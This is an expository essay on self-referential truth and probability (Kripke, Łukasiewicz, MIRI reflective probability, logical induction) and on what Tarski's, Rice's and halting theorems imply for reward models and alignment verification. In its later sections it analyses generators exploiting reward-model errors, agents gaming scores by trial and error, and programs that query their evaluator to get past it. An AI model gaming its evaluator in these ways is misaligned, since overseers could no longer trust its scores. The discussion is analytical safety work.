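The diagonal sentence for V0 causes trouble because an evaluator can give only two verdicts, and swapping them changes both. Two families of theories avoid this. One, begun by Saul Kripke, leaves some sentences without a truth value. The other replaces truth with a number from 0 to 1. Both look for a fixed point, which is an assignment of values that stays the same when used to re-evaluate every sentence, including sentences about the assignment itself. With a fixed point, a language can contain a predicate for the truth or probability of its own sentences, but it must lack certain other expressions that would destroy the fixed point.

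### Building up truth in stages

In *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), Kripke showed that the facts can make an ordinary remark paradoxical. Suppose Jones's only comment on Watergate is "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false". Normally anyone could check this by going through Nixon's assertions. But suppose those assertions divide evenly into true and false ones, apart from one more: "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." Then Jones's comment is true if and only if it is false. The paradox depends on what Nixon happened to say, so no rule about the form of sentences could exclude the paradoxical ones and keep the rest. Kripke concluded that a theory of truth has to allow such sentences and leave them without a truth value when the facts make them paradoxical.

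Kripke used the logician Stephen Kleene's rules for compound sentences with parts that lack a truth value. "Not A" has no value if A has none. "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, even if the other has no value, and false if both parts are false. Otherwise it has no value. "Some" works like a long "or". He stressed that "undefined" is the absence of a truth value and should not count as a third one.

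Kripke starts from a language without the word "true", in which every sentence is true or false. He then adds the word and defines its meaning in stages.

1. At stage 0, nothing settles which sentences "true" applies to. Sentences without the word have their usual values.
2. At stage 1, "true" applies to every sentence that was true at stage 0 and fails to apply to every sentence that was false. This gives values to more sentences.
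3. Each later stage uses the values from the stage before in the same way.
4. After all the finite stages comes one that pools their results, and the process continues from there.

Six sentences show what happens:

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Snow is white. | true | true | true | true |
| B: A is true. | none | true | true | true |
| C: B is not true. | none | none | false | false |
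| D: A is true or F is true. | none | true | true | true |
| E: E is true. | none | none | none | none |
| F: F is not true. | none | none | none | none |

Once a sentence has a truth value, it keeps it. Kleene's rules guarantee this, because filling a gap in one part of a sentence can fill a gap in the whole but never changes a value the whole already has. The language has a limited stock of sentences, so at some stage no more sentences gain values, and that stage is a fixed point. From then on, a sentence and the claim that it is true always have the same status. Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a value at this point. Most everyday uses of "true" are grounded, because they lead back to sentences that don't contain the word.

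E and F both end without a value, but for different reasons. If Kripke starts again with E counted as true, the process reaches another fixed point, in which E is true. He could equally have made it false. F, the liar sentence, has no value in any fixed point, and Kripke calls only sentences of this kind "paradoxical".

Kripke's construction does not contradict Tarski's theorem, because the theorem's proof assumes a truth predicate that is either true or false of every sentence. In Kripke's language, the liar sentence is still equivalent to the denial of its own truth, but neither has a truth value, so no contradiction follows.

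No program could carry out this construction. If the starting language is arithmetic, stage 0 already assumes every truth of arithmetic. Kripke also reports that the process continues past every finite stage and ends only at the first infinite ordinal too large for any program to describe. He shows what "true" could consistently mean for sentences about truth, given the truth about everything else, but he doesn't offer a way to find out which sentences are true.

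### Revenge

The liar sentence F is not true, since no stage of the process makes it true. But "F is not true" is F itself, which has no truth value, so the language cannot correctly state this fact about one of its own sentences. Kripke conceded this limit. His description of the stages, and words such as "grounded" and "paradoxical", belong to a richer metalanguage, and he wrote that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remained.

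Philosophers call this kind of objection revenge, because the method of escaping one paradox can be used to construct another. Suppose we add the missing word, "untrue", and let it apply to every sentence that is false or has no value. We can then form the sentence H, "H is untrue". At the start nothing counts as true, so H is untrue, which is what H states, and H becomes true. At the next stage H counts as true, so it is no longer untrue, and H becomes false. Its value keeps alternating, like the verdicts of Sifnaios's judge on the diagonal item. The construction reached a fixed point because each sentence kept its value once it had one, and adding "untrue" removes that guarantee.

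Kripke considers another repair, which he calls closing off: once the process has finished, "true" is declared not to apply to any sentence left without a value. Every sentence then has a classical truth value again, and "F is not true" is correct. But F states that F is not true, so F holds even though the predicate "true" does not apply to it. The predicate still applies only to the sentences that were true before closing off, so it is wrong about F afterwards, much as V0's score of 0.3 is wrong about D0. Defining truth for the closed-off language requires a metalanguage, as in Tarski's approach.

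Kripke doubted that anyone could construct a universal language, one that can express everything people can express. He thought his model was plausible for English as people speak it before they reflect on how truth works. That is a reasonable defence of a theory of everyday speech, but it is less help to someone who wants to know whether an evaluator has judged everything put to it.

### An evaluator that may abstain

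An evaluator that can accept, reject or abstain is in one respect a practical version of Kripke's theory. Its verdicts on sentences about its own verdicts can all be consistent and correct if it abstains on the ungrounded ones and if outputs can mention acceptance and rejection only in Kripke's restricted way. Under those conditions, "V0 does not accept this sentence" has no truth value, so V0 does not miss a truth by abstaining.

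Real outputs aren't limited to those terms. An abstention is a recorded event that ordinary English can describe, so abstaining still makes that sentence true. Kripke's gap therefore protects an evaluator only when the outputs it judges are in a language that can't describe the gap.

Part of the construction still makes a sensible procedure. When an output is about one of the evaluator's own verdicts, the evaluator could look up that verdict, and if the sentence it judged was about another verdict, look that up too. It can answer if the chain reaches a sentence that mentions no verdicts, and it abstains if the chain hasn't ended after, say, 100 steps. This evaluator would be right about "The evaluator rejected answer 12" and would abstain on D0. It would also abstain on sentences whose chains do end, but only after more than 100 steps.

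Jones's remark shows why such an evaluator should follow the chain and not just look for suspicious wording. "Most of the answers accepted yesterday were false" is usually harmless, but it is paradoxical if those answers include the wrong kind of claim about that sentence.

### Scores between true and false

Reward models return numbers, which suggests another way to deal with the liar. In Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, a sentence can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. If a sentence has value v, its negation has value 1 − v, and the claim that the sentence is true also has value v. The liar sentence is equivalent to its own negation, so its value must satisfy v = 1 − v, which gives v = 1/2.

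Adding one truth value between true and false is not enough, as Yanofsky's sentence "This sentence is false or meaningless" shows. *Infinitesimally False* points out that each further value allows a new sentence of this kind, so no finite number is enough.

The whole range from 0 to 1 does better because Łukasiewicz's connectives are continuous, meaning that a small change in the value of a part makes only a small change in the value of the whole. The graph of any continuous function from this range to itself must meet the line on which output equals input. For example, one of Łukasiewicz's two versions of "or" adds the values of its parts, up to a maximum of 1. With this "or", the sentence "Not (this sentence or this sentence)" gives v = 1 − min(1, 2v), whose solution is 1/3. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to any finite group of sentences about one another.

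A sharp threshold is not continuous, so a sentence that uses one may have no consistent value. Let v be the value of the sentence "The value of this sentence is below 0.5", and let v equal the value of the sentence's claim, which is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it isn't. Then v = 0 would make the claim correct, which requires v = 1, and v = 1 would make it incorrect, which requires v = 0, so there is no solution. If the threshold is blurred, so that the claim's value falls in a straight line from 1 at v = 0.49 to 0 at v = 0.51, there is a solution at exactly v = 0.5. A solution exists however narrow the blurred region is, as long as the drop is not vertical.

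A reward model that returns scores on a continuous scale is still subject to the diagonal argument, because each score is a stored number and a program can test exactly whether it is below 0.5. Once the score exists, D0 is either true or false. Repeated scoring also may not reach the fixed point, even though one exists. An evaluator that gave the simple liar 0.3 and then updated by the rule 1 − v would alternate between 0.7 and 0.3 and never reach 1/2.

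Infinite collections of sentences cause further trouble even without thresholds. Greg Restall showed this in 1994 with Łukasiewicz's strong "and", which gives two sentences with values a and b the combined value a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. Let R be the sentence "Some Rₙ is false", where Rₙ is n copies of R joined by this "and". If R has value 1, so does every Rₙ, and R should have value 0. If R has value 0.9, the values of the Rₙ fall by 0.1 at each step and reach 0 at R₁₀, so R should have value 1. Any other value below 1 fails in the same way.

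*Infinitesimally False* proposes giving R a value infinitesimally less than 1, so that the difference is greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. "Some" then has to range over a collection whose size N is infinitely large but still behaves like a whole number, and R gets the value 1 − 1/(N + 1). The essay acknowledges that this may only produce a series of theories, each able to express truth for smaller ones, which would bring back Tarski's hierarchy.

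### Probabilities about probabilities

Degrees of truth differ from probabilities. If the liar sentence has degree 1/2, Łukasiewicz's weaker "or" gives "the liar sentence or its negation" degree 1/2. But a probability function gives 1 to every sentence of the form "A or not A", however uncertain A is, and so keeps classical logic.

Sentences about their own probability can arise in fairly ordinary situations. In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) adapts an example about Alice, who is up for promotion. Her insecure boss will promote her if and only if her degree of belief that she will be promoted is below 1/2, and she can't fake a lack of confidence. Whatever her degree of belief, someone who knows it can work out whether she will be promoted, and she will have been wrong to be so unsure.

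In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that a language can contain a probability function for its own sentences, provided that the function may be very slightly uncertain about itself. The work came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* explains that they were dissatisfied with truth-value gaps because languages like Kripke's have no predicate for "undefined" and don't limit how many sentences are undefined, including many that nobody would call pathological.

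Their starting point is a theory T, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, and a function P that gives each sentence a number. P is coherent if it meets three conditions:

1. P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for all sentences φ and ψ.
2. P(φ) = 1 if φ is a tautology.
3. P(φ) = 0 if φ is a contradiction.

A coherent P amounts to a set of weights on models, where a model is an interpretation of the language that makes every sentence either true or false. P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. P must also give probability 1 to the axioms of T, so every theorem of T gets 1 and every sentence that T refutes gets 0. Sentences that T leaves open can get anything in between.

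They then add a new symbol to the language, Pr, which is supposed to stand for the function P. Nothing so far forces P to treat it that way. P could give φ probability 1 and also give probability 1 to the sentence "Pr(⌜φ⌝) = 0". An obvious way to rule this out is the strong reflection principle, that for every sentence φ of the extended language and all rational numbers a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

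*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a commentary on the 2013 paper, explains why no coherent function satisfies the principle. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1. Suppose P(G) is less than 1. Then, by the principle, P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1". That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) is 1, which contradicts the assumption. P(G) must therefore be 1. But then "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1" also has probability 1, and the principle read from right to left implies that P(G) is less than 1, which is again a contradiction.

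The contradiction needs both directions of the principle, and the authors keep only one:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.42, P must assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(⌜φ⌝) lies between 0.4199 and 0.4201, and likewise for every narrower interval around 0.42. It need not assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(⌜φ⌝) is exactly 0.42. This weaker principle allows P(G) = 1, because P can assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(⌜G⌝) is below 1 without P(G) actually being below 1.

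The proof that such a function exists again uses a fixed point.

1. Let 𝒜 be the set of all coherent functions on the extended language that give probability 1 to T. Any average of two members is also a member, and so is the limit of any convergent sequence of members.
2. For each P in 𝒜, write down a description of it: every sentence "a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b" for which P(φ) does lie strictly between a and b.
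3. Let f(P) be the set of all functions in 𝒜 that give probability 1 to that whole description. These functions describe P correctly, though they may not describe themselves correctly. There is always at least one, because the symbol Pr can be interpreted as P.
4. A theorem of Kakutani, which extends Brouwer's to functions with sets as values, implies that some P belongs to f(P). This P gives probability 1 to its own description.

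Kakutani's theorem requires the relation defined by f to be preserved under limits, so the intervals leave out their end points. Suppose a sequence of functions approaches P, and P(φ) lies strictly between a and b. From some point on, every function in the sequence also gives φ a value strictly between a and b, and any function that describes it correctly assigns probability 1 to the statement that the value is in that interval. A limit of these describing functions also assigns that statement probability 1. The argument would fail for exact statements such as "Pr(⌜φ⌝) = 0.3", which may be true of P without being true of any function in the sequence.

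A sentence G equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 0.3 illustrates the result. If P(G) were 0.4, P would assign probability 1 to Pr(⌜G⌝) being above 0.3. That contradicts G, so P(G) would be 0. If P(G) were 0.2, P would assign probability 1 to Pr(⌜G⌝) being below 0.3, which is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be 1. The same reasoning excludes every value except 0.3. At 0.3, P assigns probability 1 to Pr(⌜G⌝) lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but a 30 per cent probability to its being below 0.3 and a 70 per cent probability to its being 0.3 or more. In general, a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own probability is below p must receive probability exactly p, for any p above 0 and up to 1.

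### What the probabilistic result leaves out

The 2013 paper concludes that Tarski's result is in a sense "an artifact of the infinite precision demanded by reasoning about complete certainty". This seems too generous, because P is not a truth predicate. P must assign probability 1 to the sentence G, which is equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1, yet G is false if we read Pr as P. The error is tiny, since P places Pr(⌜G⌝) below 1 by less than any positive real number, but a truth predicate cannot make even that error.

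An evaluator that accepts any sentence scoring at least 0.5 illustrates the same point. The sentence "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 0.5" scores exactly 0.5, so the evaluator accepts it even though it is false. The theorem shows that a system can assign consistent probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. This is useful, and a score of 0.5 on a diagonal sentence at least avoids false confidence. But the theorem does not show that the system can be right about every sentence, so it does not affect the argument about V0.

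The proof also gives no algorithm for calculating even one value of P, because Kakutani's theorem establishes only that a suitable P exists. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) likens a coherent distribution to what a reasoner could reach after thinking forever, and notes that no computable distribution is coherent.

Finally, P cannot assign probability 1 to the reflection principle. Suppose it did, and suppose it also assigned probability 1 to the claim that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities. Take G to be equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1 again. P assigns probability 1 to G, and therefore to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1. Because P also assigns probability 1 to the reflection principle, it must assign probability 1 to the claim that "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1" has probability 1. But "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1" is equivalent to G, so P must also assign probability 1 to Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1, which contradicts Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1. The *Walkthrough* adds that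 it was not known whether some weaker principle could be both true of P and assigned probability 1 by P.

A similar obstacle appears when logicians start from axioms. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) set out basic rules for a probability predicate that applies to sentences about probability. One rule gives probability 1 to everything the theory proves. They show that the system becomes inconsistent if one adds the axiom that whenever a sentence has probability 1, the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. The inconsistency arises because the theory then proves this axiom, so the axiom must itself have probability 1. Their proof does not rule out a particular probability function that satisfies the axiom.

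Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, combines probability with Kripke's stages. Some sentences then have a range of possible probabilities, such as 0 to 1, instead of a single number. Some laws of probability also fail, and "the liar sentence or its negation" no longer gets probability 1. Another approach, in Campbell-Moore's 2016 thesis, keeps the laws of probability by repeatedly revising the interpretation of the language, but no particular interpretation is clearly the correct one.

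### A method that can run on a computer

A program can produce a series of guesses that approach a coherent probability function for arithmetic, although no program can compute such a function. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, does this with an imaginary market. Each day, every sentence has a price from 0 to 1, which is the program's current probability for that sentence. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence turns out to be true. Roughly, the prices must prevent any trader from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount and using a strategy that runs in polynomial time.

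The program meets this standard by considering more and more traders over time. Each day it merges them into one trader, with a limit on how much each can lose, and looks for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. Approximate prices are good enough, so the program can find them by searching through fractions.

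For each day n, let Dₙ be the diagonal sentence "The price of this sentence on day n is below 0.5". If the price were 0.4, the sentence would be true and a buyer would gain 0.6 per share, while at 0.6 it would be false and a seller would keep 0.6 per share. A trader who did this every day would make unlimited profits if the prices stayed away from 0.5, so the prices must approach 0.5 over time. Someone who bought at 0.4999 and sold at 0.5 could still win every time, but the rules prevent such an abrupt switch by requiring the size of each trade to vary continuously with the price. This blurs the threshold between buying and selling, and a similar blurring avoids the paradox in Łukasiewicz's logic.

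The market's prices for sentences about its own current prices also become accurate, again within a margin of error. If the price of a sentence stays clearly between 0.6 and 0.7, the price of "Today's price of that sentence is between 0.6 and 0.7" approaches 1. This property is a computable counterpart to the weakened reflection principle. If a fast program can generate a sequence of theorems, the market can also come to price those theorems highly long before anyone could have found their proofs.

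Logical induction supplies the algorithm that the 2013 proof lacks, but its prices become coherent only in the limit. On any given day they may be wildly wrong, and there is no general way to tell how many more days a particular sentence needs. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. The market is still a program that returns a score, so with a threshold of 0.5 it misclassifies Dₙ every day, although its prices for these sentences get arbitrarily close to 0.5 over time, which indicates uncertainty.

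### Which probabilities arithmetic can define

A recent result seems at first to undermine this case. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (June 2026) studied probability functions over languages that contain arithmetic. They wanted functions that were in some sense accessible to people, and took this to mean that a formula of arithmetic should at least define the function, even if no program computes it. Their first theorem is that no formula of arithmetic defines a probability function that gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic.

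Suppose a formula of arithmetic defined such a function P. If an arithmetical sentence is false, its negation is true and gets probability 1, so the sentence itself gets 0. An arithmetical sentence would then be true exactly when its probability is 1. Arithmetic could express "has probability 1", so it could define its own truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Using probabilities doesn't avoid the theorem here, because P gives every arithmetical sentence either 0 or 1.

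Mercier and colleagues traced the problem to a rule that many theories of probability include, the Gaifman condition. It requires the probability of "some number has property F" to be the limit of the probabilities of "0 has F", "0 or 1 has F", "0, 1 or 2 has F", and so on. If every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, for example, simple calculation proves each instance. Every finite batch of instances then has probability 1, so by the Gaifman condition the whole claim must have probability 1 too. The same reasoning extends step by step to more complicated sentences, until every arithmetical truth has probability 1 and every falsehood 0.

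They therefore dropped the condition and required only that P be coherent and give probability 1 to whatever the usual axioms of arithmetic prove. Some functions of this kind are definable. One construction goes through all the sentences in order and adds each to the axioms unless the sentences already there refute it, in which case it adds the negation. The resulting set is complete and consistent, and P gives 1 to its members and 0 to everything else. Mixing several such sets gives values in between. A program can approach these probabilities in the limit, as logical induction approaches its own.

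No program can compute these probabilities outright, however. If one could, it could also go through the sentences one by one, keeping either the sentence or its negation so that the sentences kept so far always have a positive joint probability. That would be an algorithm for a complete, consistent extension of arithmetic, and Gödel and Rosser showed that no such algorithm exists. Mercier and colleagues criticize probabilities that a program reaches only in the limit, because without a known rate of convergence the current guess may be far from the final value. The criticism also applies to the limiting prices of logical induction.

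The 2026 theorem is compatible with the 2013 result because Christiano and his co-authors never claimed that P both gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and can be defined by a formula of arithmetic. If T is the usual set of axioms for arithmetic, P must give probability 1 to the theorems of T, but it may give less to truths that T cannot prove. T could instead consist of all the truths of arithmetic, since the fixed-point proof works for any consistent theory. P would then give probability 1 to every arithmetical truth, so by the 2026 theorem no formula of arithmetic could define it. The 2013 proof doesn't need such a formula because it adds Pr to the language as a new symbol, and adding a symbol for a function doesn't define that function in terms of addition and multiplication.

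The two results differ on the Gaifman condition. Campbell-Moore points out that the 2013 construction fails it badly, and the sentence G that is equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1 shows why any P that obeys the weakened principle must fail it too. P gives G probability 1, so it also gives probability 1 to the claim that Pr(⌜G⌝) is below 1, and hence to the claim that it is below 1 by more than 1/n for some whole number n. But P gives probability 0 to this being true for any particular n, such as a thousand or a million, or for any n in a finite list. In the models to which P gives weight, the n that makes the claim true is infinitely large, so it is not one of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The "infinitesimal error" that makes the 2013 theorem possible is therefore an error about which numbers exist, and a probability function restricted to the ordinary numbers could not make it.

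## The case that the theorem does not reach learned evaluators

Kripke and the MIRI researchers assumed that a judge of truth is a predicate in some language, then relaxed what the predicate has to get right. A more direct reply to the argument about V0 is that Tarski's theorem is not about things like reward models. A reward model is a function from text of limited length to numbers, and nobody expects it to be right every time. Tarski also did not offer his definition of truth for English, the language most generators produce.

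### A function, not a language

Tarski applies truth and falsity to sentences, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* explains that these sentences always have meanings. A network consists of weights and arithmetical operations, none of which is a sentence. A raw reward becomes a verdict only once someone picks a threshold, so one could argue that a score of 0.3 is not an assertion and therefore cannot be wrong.

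This is a good objection to treating the network as a formal theory, but the argument about V0 requires only the outputs to contain meaningful sentences. The evaluator just has to return scores, which an output can describe.

The threshold isn't essential either. Suppose the prompt is "The reward model will score two answers to this question, 'left' and 'right'. Which one will get the lower score?" If "left" gets 2.1 and "right" gets 1.4, the correct answer is "right", and the reward model has ranked the wrong answer first. If the scores are swapped, the correct answer is "left", and the model is wrong again. Only a tie avoids the error, because then neither answer is correct. Developers use rewards to rank answers, so this counts as a mistake even if a single score isn't an assertion.

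### Tarski's restriction to formal languages

Tarski required that the rules of a formalized language identify its sentences by shape alone, and that a sentence have the same status wherever it appears. This rules out words like "this" and "here", and therefore the sentence "V0 scores this sentence below 0.5". For English, Tarski offered only an approximate solution, which was to define truth for some exactly specified language close to it.

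He did not think of formalized languages as the opposite of natural ones, though. The only ones of real interest, in his view, were fragments of natural languages or languages that people can translate into them. It is easy to make such a fragment that includes a diagonal sentence. Take his example of a language with 1,000 listed English sentences, and add one more line:

Sentence 1,001: Evaluator V scores sentence 1,001 below 0.5.

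The list specifies exactly what counts as a sentence, the new sentence doesn't contain "this", and anyone can find out whether it is true by running V. The fragment doesn't contain the word "true" either, so Tarski's method of defining truth by a list works for all 1,001 sentences, but V still misjudges the last one.

### A finite number of inputs

A model that reads at most 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of the maximum length. Because the number of inputs is finite, someone could in principle list every true sentence among them. A program could look up sentences in the list, and a very long formula of arithmetic could define it. Truth is therefore both definable and computable for a bounded set of sentences, and Tarski's theorem does not apply.

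Having finitely many inputs also blocks the diagonal argument in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, which goes through an infinite list of models and makes each one wrong on a different input. With 1,000 inputs, the argument can do this to at most 1,000 models, and the table of correct answers is never one of them. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) makes the related point that a model can make infinitely many errors only if it has infinitely many inputs.

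V still misjudges sentence 1,001. Suppose V scores it 0.2. The sentence is then true, and the correct list marks it as true. A program T that reads its verdicts from that list is right about all 1,001 sentences, but T is a different program from V.

The developers might then replace V with T. If "Evaluator V" is the name of a particular file, sentence 1,001 is still about the old file and T is still right. But if the sentence is "The evaluator now in use scores sentence 1,001 below 0.5", installing T, which accepts the sentence, makes it false, so T is wrong about it. A correct list still exists, now with "false" on the last line, but installing that list would make the sentence true again, so whichever list is in use is wrong about that line.

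The limit on length rules out the diagonal sentence only if the sentence is too long to fit. The arithmetical version for a large network is too long, but an English version can refer to the evaluator by name and takes only about ten words. Diagonal sentences are therefore a problem for an evaluator that reads English, though perhaps not for one that judges only chess moves or short equations.

### Right most of the time

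Tarski's theorem excludes a truth predicate with no errors, but developers would gladly accept an evaluator that made one error in a million. The difference between no errors and very few matters greatly in a parallel dispute about language models. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) used a diagonal argument to prove that every computable language model must give some wrong answers. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved the stronger result that there is a single set of correct answers on which every computable model fails infinitely often. They then showed that these failures can be made arbitrarily improbable.

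The two results are compatible because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. For example, if a random draw gives 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, the chance of drawing a number greater than 20 is about one in a million, even though there are infinitely many such numbers.

Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a deliberately crude program called Rote Memorizer, which stores the questions and answers in its training data and returns a blank for everything else. For any target error probability, there is a length that users' questions rarely exceed. With enough examples, the program will have stored nearly every question up to that length that users are likely to ask, so its probability of error falls below the target. The proof holds whatever the correct answers are, even if no program could compute them all.

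The amount of data the program needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues use the program only to argue that if a model makes errors often enough to cause trouble, the cause is its data or its algorithm, not a limit proved by a diagonal argument.

That seems right, and it applies equally to a table of scores. But the proof assumes that the training labels are correct or, as they note, that at least the most common label for each input is correct. It also assumes that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

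The hard cases need not be rare when the distribution is unknown. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* gives a fast method that decides whether a program halts for nearly all programs for a certain kind of Turing machine, a simple idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The exceptions become rarer as the programs get larger. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, explain that this result depends on a quirk of the machines, which is that the tape has an end on one side and most of the machines fall off it fairly quickly.

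They studied programming languages without such waste, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any given rival language. For these languages, every algorithm that tries to predict halting fails on a share of programs that never shrinks to zero, because the number of halting programs of at most n bits takes about n bits to describe. An algorithm that failed on only one program in 2ᵈ would give that number up to a small correction, which would shorten its description by roughly d bits. No much shorter description exists, so the error rate cannot approach zero.

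Generators do not write random programs, so neither result gives the error rate of an actual reward model. That rate has to be measured, and the measurement holds only for outputs like those in the sample.

### What training does to rare errors

Training a generator on a reward model deliberately changes the distribution of outputs. The usual objective is the average score minus β times the drift penalty. The best possible generator for this objective multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(r/β), where r is the score, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

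Suppose one output in a million has a flaw the reward model misses, and these outputs score one point higher than all the others. With β = 0.1, the ideal generator multiplies their odds by about 22,000, and they make up 2 per cent of its outputs. With β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and they make up 99.8 per cent. A reward model that was right 99.9999 per cent of the time before training would then misjudge nearly every output it scored. Real training usually stops well short of the ideal generator, but it moves in that direction.

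So the average-case reply is much weaker for an evaluator that trains a generator than for one that only grades a fixed supply of text. But this does little to make Tarski's theorem more relevant, because training amplifies an error only when the score is too high. The diagonal argument forces V0 to make an error but doesn't determine whether the score is too high or too low. If V0 gives its diagonal sentence 0.3, it has underrated a truth, and training steers the generator away from outputs with low scores. Developers could give the minimum score to every output that mentions the evaluator's verdicts. They would lose some true and harmless remarks, but any forced error on those outputs would then be an underrating. The same rule would produce a tie between "left" and "right".

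A generator would gain little from a diagonal sentence, even an overrated one, because it is a sensible answer to hardly any question. Ordinary flaws, such as misplaced confidence and flattery, can raise the score on almost any prompt. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) note in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that an agent rewarded for points in a game may find some undesired behaviour that earns far more than finishing the game. An agent can find that kind of weakness in the scoring by trial and error, without knowing anything about its evaluator.

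Code is the exception, since a program that runs its own evaluator and acts on the verdict could help an agent get past that evaluator. A short program can't contain an 8-gigabyte evaluator, but it could send requests to one over a network. Denying the program network access to the evaluator is probably a better defence than trying to recognise such programs by reading them.

### Rice's theorem and programs that halt

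Judging a program often means predicting what it will do, and Rice's theorem limits this. Suppose a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others don't. The theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has that property. It does not cover facts about the code itself, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which are easy to check.

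The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution to the halting problem. For example, the property might be "gives an acceptable answer to every input". To find out whether a program M halts on a certain input, we can write a new program that runs M on that input, ignores the result, and then behaves like a program known to have the property. The new program has the property exactly when M halts, because otherwise it never answers. A checker that always worked would therefore decide whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

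*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024; revised version in *Scientific Reports*, 2025) applies this to AI systems. It distinguishes two programs. A judge takes an input and an output, and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A verifier takes the code of a model and of the judge, and decides whether the judge would approve every output the model could produce.

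Their informal proof uses the same device as Moser and colleagues' program q. A model runs the verifier on its own code. If the verifier passes the model, the model gives an unacceptable output for some input, and if the verifier fails it, the model gives only acceptable outputs. The verifier is wrong either way, so no program can correctly verify every model.

A reward model is a judge, not a verifier. Melo and colleagues assume that a computable judge already exists, and their proof does not show that judging a finished output is impossible. Rice's theorem limits a reward model only when the output is itself a program and the score is meant to cover everything that program might later do.

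The theorem also does not rule out verifying a particular system. A widely reported paper used computability theory to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligent AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that this does not preclude practical work on safety. Melo and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own proof. They argue that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems, and that every system should be guaranteed to halt.

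An ordinary neural network meets this requirement because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If the input has L bits, a verifier could run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and have the judge check each result. That is usually infeasible, so Melo and colleagues prefer a filter, which runs the judge on each output as the network produces it and replaces any rejected output with a safe dummy. The guarantee is then only as good as the judge, and they admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

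An agent that calls a network in a loop may never stop. Proposed remedies include a counter that ends the run after a set number of steps, and a utility function with a penalty for running time that eventually exceeds any possible reward. The counter seems much safer, because the penalty stops an agent only if the agent really maximizes that function.

Guaranteed halting does not by itself make a system verifiable, though some of Melo and colleagues' wording suggests that it does. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program M for n steps, and output "bad" if M has finished by then and "good" if it hasn't. This program halts on every input, but it outputs "bad" for some n exactly when M halts, so no general method can decide whether programs like this ever output "bad". Exhaustive checking also requires a limit on the size of the inputs, which Melo and colleagues assume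 for their neural networks. They also make clear that a system that always halts may still be misaligned.

### All finite systems, or one

In June 2026 Gumbau Mezquita, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argued that restricting AI to finite, halting machines does not solve the problem. His argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a given sentence of ordinary logic is true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with some relations among them, such as cities and the roads between them.

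The proof again uses halting. For any program M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M as a grid, with one row for each moment and one column for each memory cell. The sentence requires the first row to hold the starting state, each later row to follow from the one before by M's rules, and some row to show M halted. If M halts after 40 steps, a grid with 41 rows makes the sentence true, but if M never halts, no finite grid does. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever, and no algorithm can decide for every M whether it does.

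Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. He thinks a general AI system needs this wider guarantee because such a system may modify itself, and nobody knows in advance which finite configuration it will become.

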